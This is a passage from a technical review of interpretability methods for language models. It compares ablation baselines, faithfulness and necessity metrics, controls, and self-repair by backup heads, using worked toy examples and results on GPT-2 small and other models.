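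Luo and colleagues present their diffusion model as a tool for steering and probing, not for causal attribution, which means identifying the components that produce a behaviour. Fluent text is weak evidence for attribution, because a language model can write fluently even if the intervention works through an unusual route. The diffusion model also handles one token position at a time, so it can't detect a conflict between an altered activation and those at neighbouring positions. It receives no information about the input or the intended label, so after an ablation it might restore some of the information that the researcher removed, or insert something else that looks natural.

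Researchers could test the repair directly on a network whose mechanism they already know. The repair should turn off hidden pathways, like unit 3 in the ReLU circuit, while preserving effects that pass through ordinary units, like unit 1.

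## Measuring the effect: output metric, scale, controls and self-repair

The result of replacing an activation depends on both the replacement method and how the researcher measures the change in output. In a matched pair, each input has its own answer, so an obvious measure is to compare the logits of the two answers. Without a pair, there may be no particular wrong answer to compare with the right one. The main options are then the loss on the true label, the divergence from the model's original output, and the difference between two outputs that the researcher picks.

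### Scoring an output without a partner's answer

The loss on the true label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the actual next token. It can be computed for any text, but it only measures how well the model predicts. Li and Janson imagine a model that computes a good prediction and then adds noise, which changes its outputs without making them better or worse on average. An account of the model that leaves out the noise looks complete by this metric, even though it fails to match many of the model's individual outputs.

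Divergence from the original output, usually measured as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the full next-token distributions before and after the ablation. It needs no labels, and it needs fewer examples for a stable estimate because it uses the intact model's probability for every token, whereas a text shows only one of the tokens that could have come next. However, it also includes changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

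A difference between two logits is more specific and doesn't require paired inputs. In the punctuation task, d compares "?" with "." on any sentence. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for subject-verb agreement in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. In one experiment, they select neurons using zeros as the reference instead of a partner sentence, but they still score the model by comparing the singular and plural forms of the verb.

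Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference because it cancels anything that affects both answers equally, such as a head that makes every name more likely. Heimersheim and Nanda add that it is nearly linear in what each component contributes to the residual stream. Probability is not linear in this way, so adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting value. Accuracy changes only when the top answer changes, so it can miss a component that makes a partial contribution.

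The logit difference can also mislead when a researcher restores activations in a corrupted run. Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that breaks the model, so that it no longer prefers either answer, brings the difference to 0 and appears to restore half the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two answers separately.

Some tasks have no natural second answer. For arithmetic, Naganna and colleagues divide the logit of the correct answer by the highest logit in the vocabulary. But logits have no fixed zero point. If the correct answer has a logit of 10 and the highest is 12, the ratio is 0.83. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged but raises the ratio to 0.91. Subtracting the highest logit among the other tokens from the correct answer's logit would avoid this problem.

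| Measure | What it requires | What scores well | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true label | The actual next token | Predicting the text | Changes that leave the average loss the same |
| Divergence from the original output | The intact model's output | Reproducing the model, mistakes included | Whether a change helped or hurt |
| Difference between two chosen logits | Two candidate answers | Preferring one answer to the other | Changes to both answers alike, or to other tokens |

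For open-ended text, divergence is usually the only one of the three metrics that measures the model's behaviour without requiring a choice of candidate answers. If there are two candidate answers, it makes sense to report the logit difference as well.

### Components that make the model worse

Some components lower the probability of the correct answer. In an invented example with two possible answers, the intact model gives the correct one a probability of 0.6, and ablating a component raises this to 0.8. The loss on the true label falls from 0.51 to 0.22 and the logit difference rises from 0.41 to 1.39, so the component is harmful by both measures. The divergence is 0.10, but it would be the same if the ablation had lowered the probability to about 0.37, so divergence shows that the component matters but not whether it helps or hurts.

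Divergence counts any change from the full model's output, whether it helps or hurts performance, which is useful for judging a circuit. Li and Janson point out that a model may do worse on one kind of text as a tradeoff for doing better on others, so a circuit that keeps only the helpful components can have a lower loss on the true labels than the full model. No circuit can beat the full model on divergence, because the full model's divergence from itself is zero.

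Probability is a poor measure for finding harmful components, because it can't fall below zero. Zhang and Nanda tested this on two heads in GPT-2 small that work against the correct name in IOI. After they swapped the repeated name for the other one, the model gave the original answer a probability of only 0.03. Restoring a harmful head could therefore lower the probability by at most 0.03, while their threshold for detecting a head was a drop of 0.027. One head scored −0.022 and went undetected. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability started at 0.0005 and neither head was detected. The logit difference still revealed both heads.

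### Normalised faithfulness and its denominator

Raw logit differences are hard to compare across tasks and models, so researchers usually report normalised faithfulness, (m(circuit) − m(∅)) / (m(full model) − m(∅)), where m(∅) is the result with every component ablated. The ablation baseline therefore sets the zero point of the scale as well as the values that replace everything outside the circuit. The invented example below isolates the effect on the zero point by holding the circuit's logit difference at 3 under every baseline and the full model's at 4.

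| Baseline | Everything ablated | Calculation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 7 / 8 | 0.88 |
| B | 0 | 3 / 4 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 1 / 2 | 0.50 |
| D | 3.9 | −0.9 / 0.1 | −9 |

The circuit performs equally well in every row, but its score ranges from 0.88 to −9. A baseline that does more damage to the model makes the same circuit look better, because the circuit then recovers a larger share of the gap between the ablated and intact models. Baseline D leaves the behaviour almost intact, as a mean taken only over questions would in the punctuation task, so the denominator is close to zero and the score is meaningless. If the fully ablated model scored higher than the intact one, the denominator would be negative and better circuits would get lower scores.

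The problem in the last row occurs in practice. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a task variant on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored almost as well with everything ablated as with nothing ablated. Two estimates of the same circuit's faithfulness could then differ by about 122 percentage points just because they used different test examples. Publishing the three raw values beside the ratio would make such cases easy to spot.

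Redwood Research's percentage of loss recovered has a different zero point, the loss after shuffling the correct labels. *Causal scrubbing* notes that this loss is higher than that of a calibrated guess made without any information. The gap can be large. Suppose a model always gives the correct one of two equally common answers a probability of 0.9. Its loss is 0.105, and shuffling the labels raises it to 1.204. A model that always answered 50/50 would have a loss of 0.693, which counts as

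(1.204 − 0.693) / (1.204 − 0.105) = 46%

of the loss recovered, although it knows nothing about the input.

### Scores above 100% and below zero

A circuit scores above 100% when it performs the task better than the full model, often because it leaves out components that oppose the behaviour. Suppose helpful components add 6 to the logit difference and harmful ones subtract 2, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the helpful components scores 150%. A circuit with only two-thirds of the helpful components scores 100%, and you can't tell from that score that it omits the other third and all the harmful ones. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

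If the denominator is positive, a score below zero means the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model. The circuit may contain mainly components that favour the wrong answer, or the replacement values may conflict with the activations kept in the circuit.

Researchers differ in how they treat overshoot. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports values above 100% unchanged. In their causal tracing experiments, Li and Janson give no credit for raising the probability of a prompt's correct answer above its original value, so overshoot on one prompt can't offset a shortfall on another. Summary scores across circuit sizes also differ in whether they allow this offsetting. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) describes two such scores, the area under the faithfulness curve and the area between the curve and 1. If a circuit scores 0.6 over half the range of sizes and 1.4 over the other half,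 the first measure averages to a perfect 1, while the second gives an average error of 0.4.

### Testing sufficiency and necessity

Faithfulness tests sufficiency: whether the circuit can produce the behaviour when everything else is ablated. To test necessity, the researcher ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model alone:

necessity = (m(full model) − m(circuit ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(∅)).

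A score of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating everything. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* uses this formula with a corrupted run as the zero point, and *Slaying the Hydra* calls a similar measure "kill". Arora and colleagues report completeness, which equals 1 minus necessity, so their ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. Neither test requires a matched pair when the baseline is a mean or another constant.

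As with noising and denoising, neither score implies the other. A circuit that contains one of two interchangeable routes has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) found high sufficiency with low necessity in a Llama model with about 3 billion parameters. Under zero ablation, a comparison set of heads preserved much of the accuracy by itself, but removing it did far less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that the model contains redundant heads, or that zeroing the heads outside the comparison set removed interference.

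A single late component may also produce high sufficiency. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's clean value recovers the answer even if the head is still corrupted, because that value includes the head's contribution.

A component can also score high on necessity merely because the model needs it for all text, in which case removing it will damage any task. *Slaying the Hydra* checks for this by ablating the same circuit and measuring the damage to the model's other tasks.

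### Random sets of the same size

A score of 80% is impressive only if other sets of components score much lower. The simplest control is to draw many random sets of the same size, run the same test on each, and see where the circuit ranks among them. With 99 random sets, a circuit that beats them all has a p-value of 1/100, the smallest possible with that many draws. If the ablation uses trained constants, each random set needs its own training run, as in Li and Janson's check on optimal ablation. Otherwise the comparison will favour the circuit.

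A circuit's size should be measured by how much of the model the test leaves intact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits for copying sequences in Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They evaluated each circuit in two ways, by keeping only its selected edges or by keeping every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method. Under that method, a random set with the same number of selected edges could be an unfair control, because edges scattered over many components would leave more of the model intact.

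Random sets of components are often too weak a control because most components have little to do with any given task. A stricter control matches the circuit in other respects, such as which layers its components are in or how much damage removing them does.

### Individual examples and random draws

An average can hide large errors in opposite directions, which may cancel in causal scrubbing. When a circuit's performance is reported as a percentage of the full model's, the result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. In an invented example with two prompts, the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on the first prompt, and they are 0.1 and 0.5 on the second. Averaging the logit differences first gives 1.75/2.05, or 85%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 500%, gives 288%.

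Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found this effect in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by averaging before taking the percentage, and averaging the percentages instead gave substantially higher scores. The middle half of the scores for individual prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few scores reached tens of thousands of percent. Scores were also consistently higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many single prompts, and they recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

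Scores vary partly by chance, depending on which prompts are in the test set, which donors the researcher draws and which random sets serve as controls. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* estimates that two scores for the same circuit can differ by 2.8 to 7.5 percentage points on sequence-completion tasks, depending on the model, when only the sample of test examples changes. The estimate was higher for some other tasks. A five-point difference between two circuits may therefore be due to chance. Researchers can resample the test prompts many times, recompute the score each time and report the range.

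If a comparison finds no difference, the researcher should also state how large a difference it could have detected. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that circuits did better on words of the same frequency as the words used to extract them. They calculated that the smallest accuracy advantage their test had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

### Self-repair

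When one component is ablated, later components can make up for some of the loss. This is called self-repair, and it causes the ablation to understate the component's role in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an earlier study in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution. If a head adds 2 to a logit difference and a backup restores 1.4 after its removal, the measured drop is only 0.6.

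The backup heads in the IOI circuit are a well-documented case of self-repair. Wang and colleagues identified eight of them, which stand in for the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main heads in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

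The drop of 0.28 measures how well the model can do without the main heads. To measure how much the intact model relies on them, a researcher can block the self-repair. Gong and colleagues removed the main heads and held the eight backups at their intact-model values, which lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. The frozen values come from the same input, so this test doesn't require a matched input either.

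### Finding backups by conditional co-ablation

Backups are hard to find because ablating one by itself may do nothing. A simplified version of an example in Gong and colleagues' proof shows why. Let

d = 4(q + (1 − q)b),

where q is the main component, b is the backup, both normally equal 1, and ablation sets them to 0. Ablating either one leaves d at 4, while ablating both reduces it to 0. In the intact model, changing b has no effect on d, just like changing a component that the model never uses. No score based only on each component's activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish the two.

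Conditional co-ablation compares each candidate's effect before and after the removal of the main components:

1. Run the intact model and save its logits, z₀.
2. Ablate each candidate u by itself and save the logits, z_u.
3. Remove the main components S together and save the logits, z_S.
4. Keep S removed, ablate each candidate as well, and save the logits, z_{S,u}.
5. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown, E(z_S − z_{S,u}) − E(z₀ − z_u).

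Here E is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model, averaged over prompts. Adding the same amount to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor E. For small changes, E is about twice the KL divergence. Computing E doesn't require specifying a correct or wrong answer, so the method can be used on data without pairs or labels.

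Gong and colleagues tested the ranking on the 141 heads in GPT-2 small other than the main three. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average and a perfect one scores 1.

| Replacement value | Single ablation | Conditional co-ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
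| Activation from another prompt | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with the usual mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

The choice of baseline changed the single-ablation ranking by up to 0.15, but single ablation did much worse than conditional co-ablation with every baseline. The comparison doesn't cover the usual form of resampling, because the researchers drew one replacement for each head in the third and fourth rows and kept it fixed, so these replacements also acted as constants.

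The result also depends on removing the right components. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets that matched the main heads in depth, damage to the task and overall change in output. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead of the main heads gave an average AUC of only 0.40. This is strong evidence that the method detects backups for particular heads rather than a general response to damage, but the researcher must already know the main components to use it.

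Other results are less clear-cut. Only four of the eight documented backups ranked in the top eight heads. A simple correlation between each head's activity and that of the main heads, with no ablation, reached an AUC of 0.93. Gong and colleagues also removed their top eight heads along with the main three and compared the effect with that of removing the documented backups. The logit differences were 0.99 apart, which they describe as a close match, but the gap was only 1.24 for eight random heads. The output distributions distinguished the selected heads from the random ones more clearly, with a divergence of 0.17 for the selected heads and 0.47 for the random ones.

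The AUC is more uncertain than its spread across prompt samples suggests. With zero ablation, it varied by only about 0.004 between samples, but accounting for the small number of backup heads gives a 95% interval of 0.885 to 0.986. Neither figure includes variation between models or circuits.

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the documented backups belong to one templated task, so we can infer very little about large models from these scores. Gong and colleagues also tested the method on eight other models, none with more than 9 billion parameters, using repeated sequences of random tokens. Adding the heads it selected to a circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight models, but better than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads, a stricter control, in only five. Across 12 further tests on several kinds of heads, the ranking agreed with a direct measure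 of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. None of these tests could be checked against a list of known backups, and none measured how much self-repair occurs when a large model processes or generates ordinary text.

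## How the baseline changes which components seem to matter

Two baselines can rank the same components differently. The disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is better, because nobody knows for certain what each component of a real network does. If we instead build a model small enough to compute by hand, we decide what every part does, so we can see whether each baseline makes a component seem more or less important than it is.

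### A model with four terms

Let the output be

Y = A + B + C² + D·E.

A is always 5. B, C and D are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of one another, and E always equals D. C² and D·E are therefore always 1, so the output is 7 + B, which is either 8 or 6.

We now ablate one component at a time and average the squared difference between the new output and the original one:

- Setting A to zero lowers the output by 5, an error of 25. Setting B to zero moves the output by 1 in one direction or the other, an error of 1. Setting C or D to zero turns a term that is always 1 into 0, which is again an error of 1.
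- Mean ablation leaves A at 5, so the error is 0. B, C and D all have a mean of 0, so their errors are the same as under zero ablation.
- Resampling also leaves A at 5. A donor's value of B is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the average error is (0 + 4)/2 = 2. A donor's value of C is 1 or −1, and its square is 1 either way, so the error is 0. A donor's D agrees with E half the time. Otherwise D·E is −1 instead of 1, and the average error is again 2.
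- Optimal ablation sets A to 5 and C to 1 or −1, with no error. If a constant b replaces B, the average of (b − B)² is b² + 1, which is smallest at b = 0, where it equals 1. If a constant d replaces D, the average of (dE − 1)² is d² + 1, so the best constant is again 0 and the error is 1.

| Component | Zero | Mean | Resampling | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
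| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

E has the same errors as D. Zero ablation ranks A far above the other components, mean ablation ranks B, C and D equally, and only B, D and E seem to matter under the other two baselines.

### The direction of each bias

If the later layers just add a component to the output, as they do with A and B, and the component has mean μ and variance σ², then ablating it causes a mean squared error of μ² + σ² under zero ablation, σ² under mean ablation and 2σ² under resampling. A is the same on every input, so its zero-ablation score comes entirely from μ², and it can't explain why the output is sometimes 8 and sometimes 6. Zero ablation therefore overstates the importance of components like A for questions about differences between inputs. A does explain why the output is around 7 rather than around 2, and the other three baselines don't detect this effect.

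Component C varies without affecting the output, but zero and mean ablation both overstate its importance because they set it to 0, a value it never takes. These ablations can also understate a component's importance. In the example of the model trained with dropout, they activated a fallback that hid the component's role.

For B, resampling gives twice the error of the optimal constant. Half of the error comes from losing B's true value and half from inserting a false one. When the measure is squared error, resampling doubles the error for every component that later layers read linearly, so their ranking doesn't change. With other measures, the factor varies. It was about three in the punctuation example, where the measure was a divergence between probabilities.

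D and E are harder to classify. The model does use D, since a wrong D would give a wrong output, but D and E together contribute a constant 1. Replacing both at once gives these errors:

| How D and E get their new values | Error |
|---|---|
| Zero or the mean for both | 1 |
| A separate donor for each | 2 |
| One donor for both | 0 |
| Constants optimised one at a time (0 and 0) | 1 |
| Constants optimised together (1 and 1, or −1 and −1) | 0 |

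A ranking based on single ablations therefore lists D and E among the important components, even though a circuit can leave both out without losing performance if their replacement activations come from the same donor or if their constants were trained together.

A matched pair would identify only B. If the partner input differs only in B, copying B from it gives an error of 4, and copying any other component changes nothing. A partner that differed in D and E would be useless because its output would be the same as the original's. Compared with the matched pair, zero ablation also identifies A, C, D and E, mean ablation also identifies C, D and E, and the other two also identify D and E.

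These patterns suggest a way to learn something from the disagreements. A researcher without a matched pair can run several baselines on one component and compare:

| Pattern of errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Large under zero, small under the mean | The component's output is nearly constant |
| Large under the mean, small under resampling | The component varies, but later layers ignore the variation |
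| About twice as large under resampling as under the mean | Later layers use the variation, roughly linearly |
| Large alone, small when replaced with others from one donor | The component has to agree with the others |

Components of real networks mix these cases, and the factor of two holds only for squared error, so the patterns are hints for further experiments.

### Heads and layers in GPT-2 small

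Li and Janson compared six kinds of ablation on the 156 attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small. With each kind, they ablated each component by itself on the IOI task and ranked the components by how much the output diverged from the model's original output. They then compared these rankings, using paired ablation with three random names in the partner prompt as the reference.

| Baseline | Rank correlation with paired ablation | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this baseline's (median component) |
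|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.833 | 31.7% |
| Resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Paired | 1 | 88.9% |

Agreement with the reference is lowest for zero ablation and highest for optimal ablation. The last column compares effect sizes. For the median component, zero ablation gives about nine times the loss of the optimal constant, resampling between five and six times, and the mean three times. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess over the optimal constant to spoofing, which would then account for about 82% of the median component's loss under resampling. Resampling also gives nearly twice the loss of the mean, as it does for B, although the measure here is a divergence and ratios of medians are only a rough guide.

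Mean ablation and resampling can disagree with each other even though they have almost the same correlation with paired ablation. Two rankings that each correlate with a third at 0.83 may have a correlation with each other as low as 0.37. In the four-term model, for example, the two baselines disagree about C.

The choice of reference distribution made little difference to the overall ranking. The correlations are 0.825 and 0.833, even though only the three-name prompts remove the signal of a repeated name. A few heads that carry this signal could still have changed rank a lot, because the correlations are calculated over 156 components.

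The comparison also depends on how good the reference, paired ablation, is. Li and Janson consider it the best of the earlier estimates of deletion when good partner prompts can be written, but it misses components that behave the same on both prompts. A baseline that correctly detects these components will therefore agree less with the reference. Zero ablation's low correlation probably reflects both arbitrary damage and some correct detections of this kind, and the correlation can't separate the two.

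### Six choices behind one faithfulness score

The baseline matters for whole circuits as well, and it interacts with other details of the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define a test of a circuit:

- the size of the units, such as layers, heads or neurons
- whether to replace a component's whole output, single edges, or complete paths from input to output
- the replacement value
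- whether to replace it at all token positions or only some
- whether to damage a clean run or restore a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven well-known studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. Their published scores are therefore not directly comparable.

To see how much the choices matter, they retested the handmade IOI circuit, which had originally scored 87%, varying three of the choices in all combinations. One was the replacement value, which was either the mean activation over 100 three-name prompts or the activation from a corrupted prompt with the same template. They call the second option resample ablation, but it is a form of paired ablation because the corrupted prompt shares the original's wording.

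| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Corrupted prompt's activations instead of means | Lower |
| Edges instead of whole components | Substantially higher |
| All token positions instead of those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| More prompts in the average | Steadily higher |

The drop in score from mean to paired ablation was statistically significant when Miller and colleagues replaced whole components (p = 0.00001) but not when they replaced edges. When they replaced edges at specified positions, the median score was well above 100%. They find this worrying because this version of the test best matches the original study's description of its circuit as a set of edges at particular positions. They think scores above 100% or below zero would have lowered the original researchers' confidence and might have led them to a different set of edges.

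The effect of replacing edges instead of whole components also varies, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount can't correct for a test's granularity. Keeping only the specified edges raised the score on the IOI circuit but sharply lowered the accuracy of the sequence-copying circuits that Makou and colleagues studied. These results don't contradict each other, because the IOI test measured a logit difference, which can rise when opposing components lose their influence, while the other test measured accuracy.

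The four-term model offers an explanation for the effect of the number of prompts. An average over a few donors lies between resampling and mean ablation. If we replace B with the average of n donors, the error is

1 + 1/n,

where the 1 comes from losing B's true value and 1/n from the chance error in the average. One donor gives 2, the resampling result. Seven donors, about the number that the original IOI study averaged for each template, give 1.14, and very many give 1. C behaves in the opposite way. Its error is 0 with one donor, 0.77 with seven and 1 with very many, because a larger average is more likely to fall near the harmful value of 0. The steady improvement on IOI is what we would expect if most components outside the circuit behave more like B than like C.

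Miller and colleagues repeated the tests on a handmade circuit for the Docstring task. When they replaced edges, the circuit scored much better with mean activations than with activations from the corrupted prompt. They point out that researchers testing edges might have trusted this circuit less than its discoverers did if they had used the corrupted prompt, and more if they had used means. Restricting the circuit to its specified token positions also produced low scores, which suggests that much of its computation happens at other positions.

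### When the replacement changes the task

The third circuit that Miller and colleagues tested helps a model with 2.8 billion parameters recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Each corrupted prompt names an athlete from a different sport. When they replaced all of the model's activations with means, the model chose the right sport about 33% of the time, as a random guess would. When they used the corrupted prompt's activations instead, accuracy was 0%, because those activations are evidence for a wrong sport. The circuit by itself also scored 0% with the corrupted prompt's activations, but did much better with means. This doesn't refute the original study, which aimed to find where the model recalls the fact, not a complete circuit. But the baseline does change the circuit's task, because the circuit has to outweigh evidence for a wrong sport when the activations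 come from a corrupted prompt, whereas with means it has to supply the right sport where there is no evidence for any.

When two circuits found in a trained model conflict, a researcher can always suspect that one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues removed this possibility by using Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One such program computes, at each token, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w it returns 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The compiled model has an edge from the input to an attention head, and the program uses this edge only for the position of each token.

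The edge carries token positions, which are the same for every input. If a researcher replaces its value with the value from another input, the head receives the same positions and the output doesn't change. If the researcher replaces the value with zeros, the head loses the positions and the program fails. As with component A, the edge therefore belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another input, even though this network's mechanism is fully documented.

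The difference had already affected an earlier evaluation of three automatic methods for finding circuits. The evaluation used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, but the methods replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, and none fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the circuit that is correct under corrupted-input replacement. After they adapted two of the methods to work on single edges, all three recovered this circuit perfectly on both compiled programs they tested.

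Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. For IOI, they recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is only how it chooses between the names. The distinction is sound, but researchers can also study the broader question by using a mean over general text, which avoids moving every component to an arbitrary value.

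### Different winners under different baselines

Researchers often use faithfulness to choose between circuits, so it matters whether the baseline changes how the circuits rank. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues scored the same circuits under three baselines. They tested the handmade circuits and others found by three automatic methods. ACDC removes edges one by one as long as the output barely changes, EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients, and Edge Pruning trains a mask over all the edges. The table gives normalised faithfulness, where 1 matches the full model.

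| Circuit | Mean | Paired | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, handmade | 0.956 | 0.644 | 0.906 |
| IOI, ACDC | 1.167 | 0.887 | 0.869 |
| IOI, EAP-IG | 0.987 | 0.905 | 0.985 |
| IOI, Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 1.002 | 0.971 |
| Docstring, handmade | 1.017 | 0.765 | 0.998 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 129 edges | 0.729 | 0.918 | 1.006 |
| Docstring, ACDC with 52 edges | 0.990 | 0.866 | 0.898 |
| Docstring, EAP-IG | 0.651 | 0.842 | 1.043 |

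On IOI, the Edge Pruning circuit is the furthest from 1 under mean ablation and the closest under paired ablation. On Docstring, the handmade circuit is nearly perfect under mean ablation, the worst of the four under paired ablation, and the closest to 1 under optimal constants. A researcher who reported only one type of ablation would therefore recommend a different circuit depending on the type. Part of the pattern arises because Zhang and colleagues picked the EAP-IG and Edge Pruning circuits for scoring at least 0.85 under paired ablation on other data.

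A circuit that keeps more of the model leaves less for the baseline to alter. The EAP-IG circuit for IOI has 6,498 edges, and its three scores lie within 0.08 of each other. The Edge Pruning circuits have between 256 and 268 edges, and their scores span more than 0.5. Size is not the only factor, since on Docstring the EAP-IG circuit has more edges than either ACDC circuit, yet its scores vary the most.

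*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) reports a much larger effect for circuits with very few edges. Its method trains a small set of weights added to a model to concentrate a behaviour into as few edges as possible, while paired ablation replaces everything else. With the smallest Docstring circuits the method accepted, three models each answered between 97% and 100% of test prompts correctly under paired ablation. Senthil Kumar then tested Docstring circuits of fixed sizes in the same models under mean ablation.

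| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy under mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The model has to rank the right argument name above three others from the same function, so guessing would score 0.25. A score of 0.00 suggests that the ablated models consistently favor a wrong name instead of guessing. The circuit that survived kept the largest share of its model's edges. Three circuits are too few to establish a trend, but Senthil Kumar saw the same pattern in circuits from the unmodified models. Circuits that left out a comparable share of the edges were similarly sensitive to the baseline, and the ones that withstood other baselines generally kept most of the model. So Senthil Kumar doesn't claim that the small circuits would work with all other activity set to zero.

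### Conclusions that survive a second baseline

Scores for single circuits vary a lot with the baseline, but some comparisons are consistent. Zhang and colleagues' main claim is that circuits reproduce a model's correct answers far more often than its mistakes. On IOI, this is true of all four circuits under all three baselines, and the gap between the two rates ranges from 46 to 92 percentage points. The claim is less secure on Docstring. The EAP-IG circuit reproduces mistakes slightly more often than correct answers under means, equally often under paired ablation, and 30 points less often under optimal constants. Depending on the baseline, someone testing this circuit could conclude that it explains the model's mistakes as well as its successes, or that it clearly doesn't.

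Zhang and colleagues also checked whether their repair of the handmade IOI circuit depended on mean ablation. With mean ablation, restoring 63 combinations of head and position had raised the share of reproduced errors from 14% to 75%, while random additions with a similar structure reached between 17% and 41%. With paired ablation, the same repair raised the share from 41% to 61% and agreement on correct answers from 91% to 98%. The repair therefore helped under both baselines, but by different amounts. Switching from mean to paired ablation without adding any heads raised the share of reproduced errors by 27 points, more than the 20 points that the repair added under paired ablation.

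*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests whether circuits differ between tasks, using six tasks and five models. The circuits consist of either heads and MLP layers or individual MLP neurons. For heads and layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy only slightly more than ablating the circuits of other tasks. The average difference is 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. Neuron circuits are much more specific to their task, but they vary between examples. A typical example's circuit shares about 4% of its neurons with the task's overall circuit, compared with 78 to 89% for heads and layers.

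The main experiments use zero ablation, and repeating them with mean ablation led to the same conclusions. This is good evidence for the specificity claim, because that claim compares two ablations under the same baseline. If zeros do extra damage to any set of components, they damage both circuits, and much of the effect cancels in the comparison. The repeat is weaker evidence about the overlap between examples, because those figures come from gradient-based scores that don't involve zeros or means, so changing the ablation baseline couldn't have affected them.

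Conditional co-ablation ranked the backup heads in GPT-2 small about equally well under all four baselines, perhaps because it also compares two effects measured under the same baseline.

Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, varied the replacement more systematically. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of the letters B and C and recorded how its preference between two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 out of 200. They then searched for small sets of attention heads that carry this effect of the count, separately for four orderings of the letters. Two scores describe each set. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when the heads are ablated at the last token:

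removal = 1 − |effect with the heads ablated| / |original effect|.

Recovery measures how closely the count effect reappears when the heads' outputs are replaced by their averages from prompts with the other count. In the original experiment, zeroing sets of 1 to 12 heads removed between 65.5% and 91.6% of the effect. Zeroing random heads from the same layers removed between 2% and 7%.

These scores should depend less on the baseline than an ordinary ablation loss does. Suppose later layers read a head's output h linearly, so that the model's preference is s·h + r, where r stands for everything else. Replacing h with a constant a makes the preference s·a + r for both counts, so the difference between the two counts is the difference in r, whatever the value of a. Zero, the mean and any other constant therefore give the same removal score, and a head like component A, whose output never changes,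 scores zero under any of them.

Real heads also act through non-linear steps, so some dependence on the baseline remains. In a separate audit, Li and colleagues repeated the measurements with eight ways of replacing the heads' outputs. The table gives the lowest score from any of the eight.

| Order of the letters | Lowest removal | Lowest recovery |
|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| All Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
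| Alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

Every score stayed well above zero even with the least favourable replacement, so the finding that these heads carry much of the count effect doesn't depend on one baseline. But the choice of replacement affects whether a set of heads meets the thresholds Li and colleagues had set, which were 0.85 for removal and 0.70 for recovery. No ordering met the removal threshold under all eight replacements, and only two met the recovery threshold under all eight.

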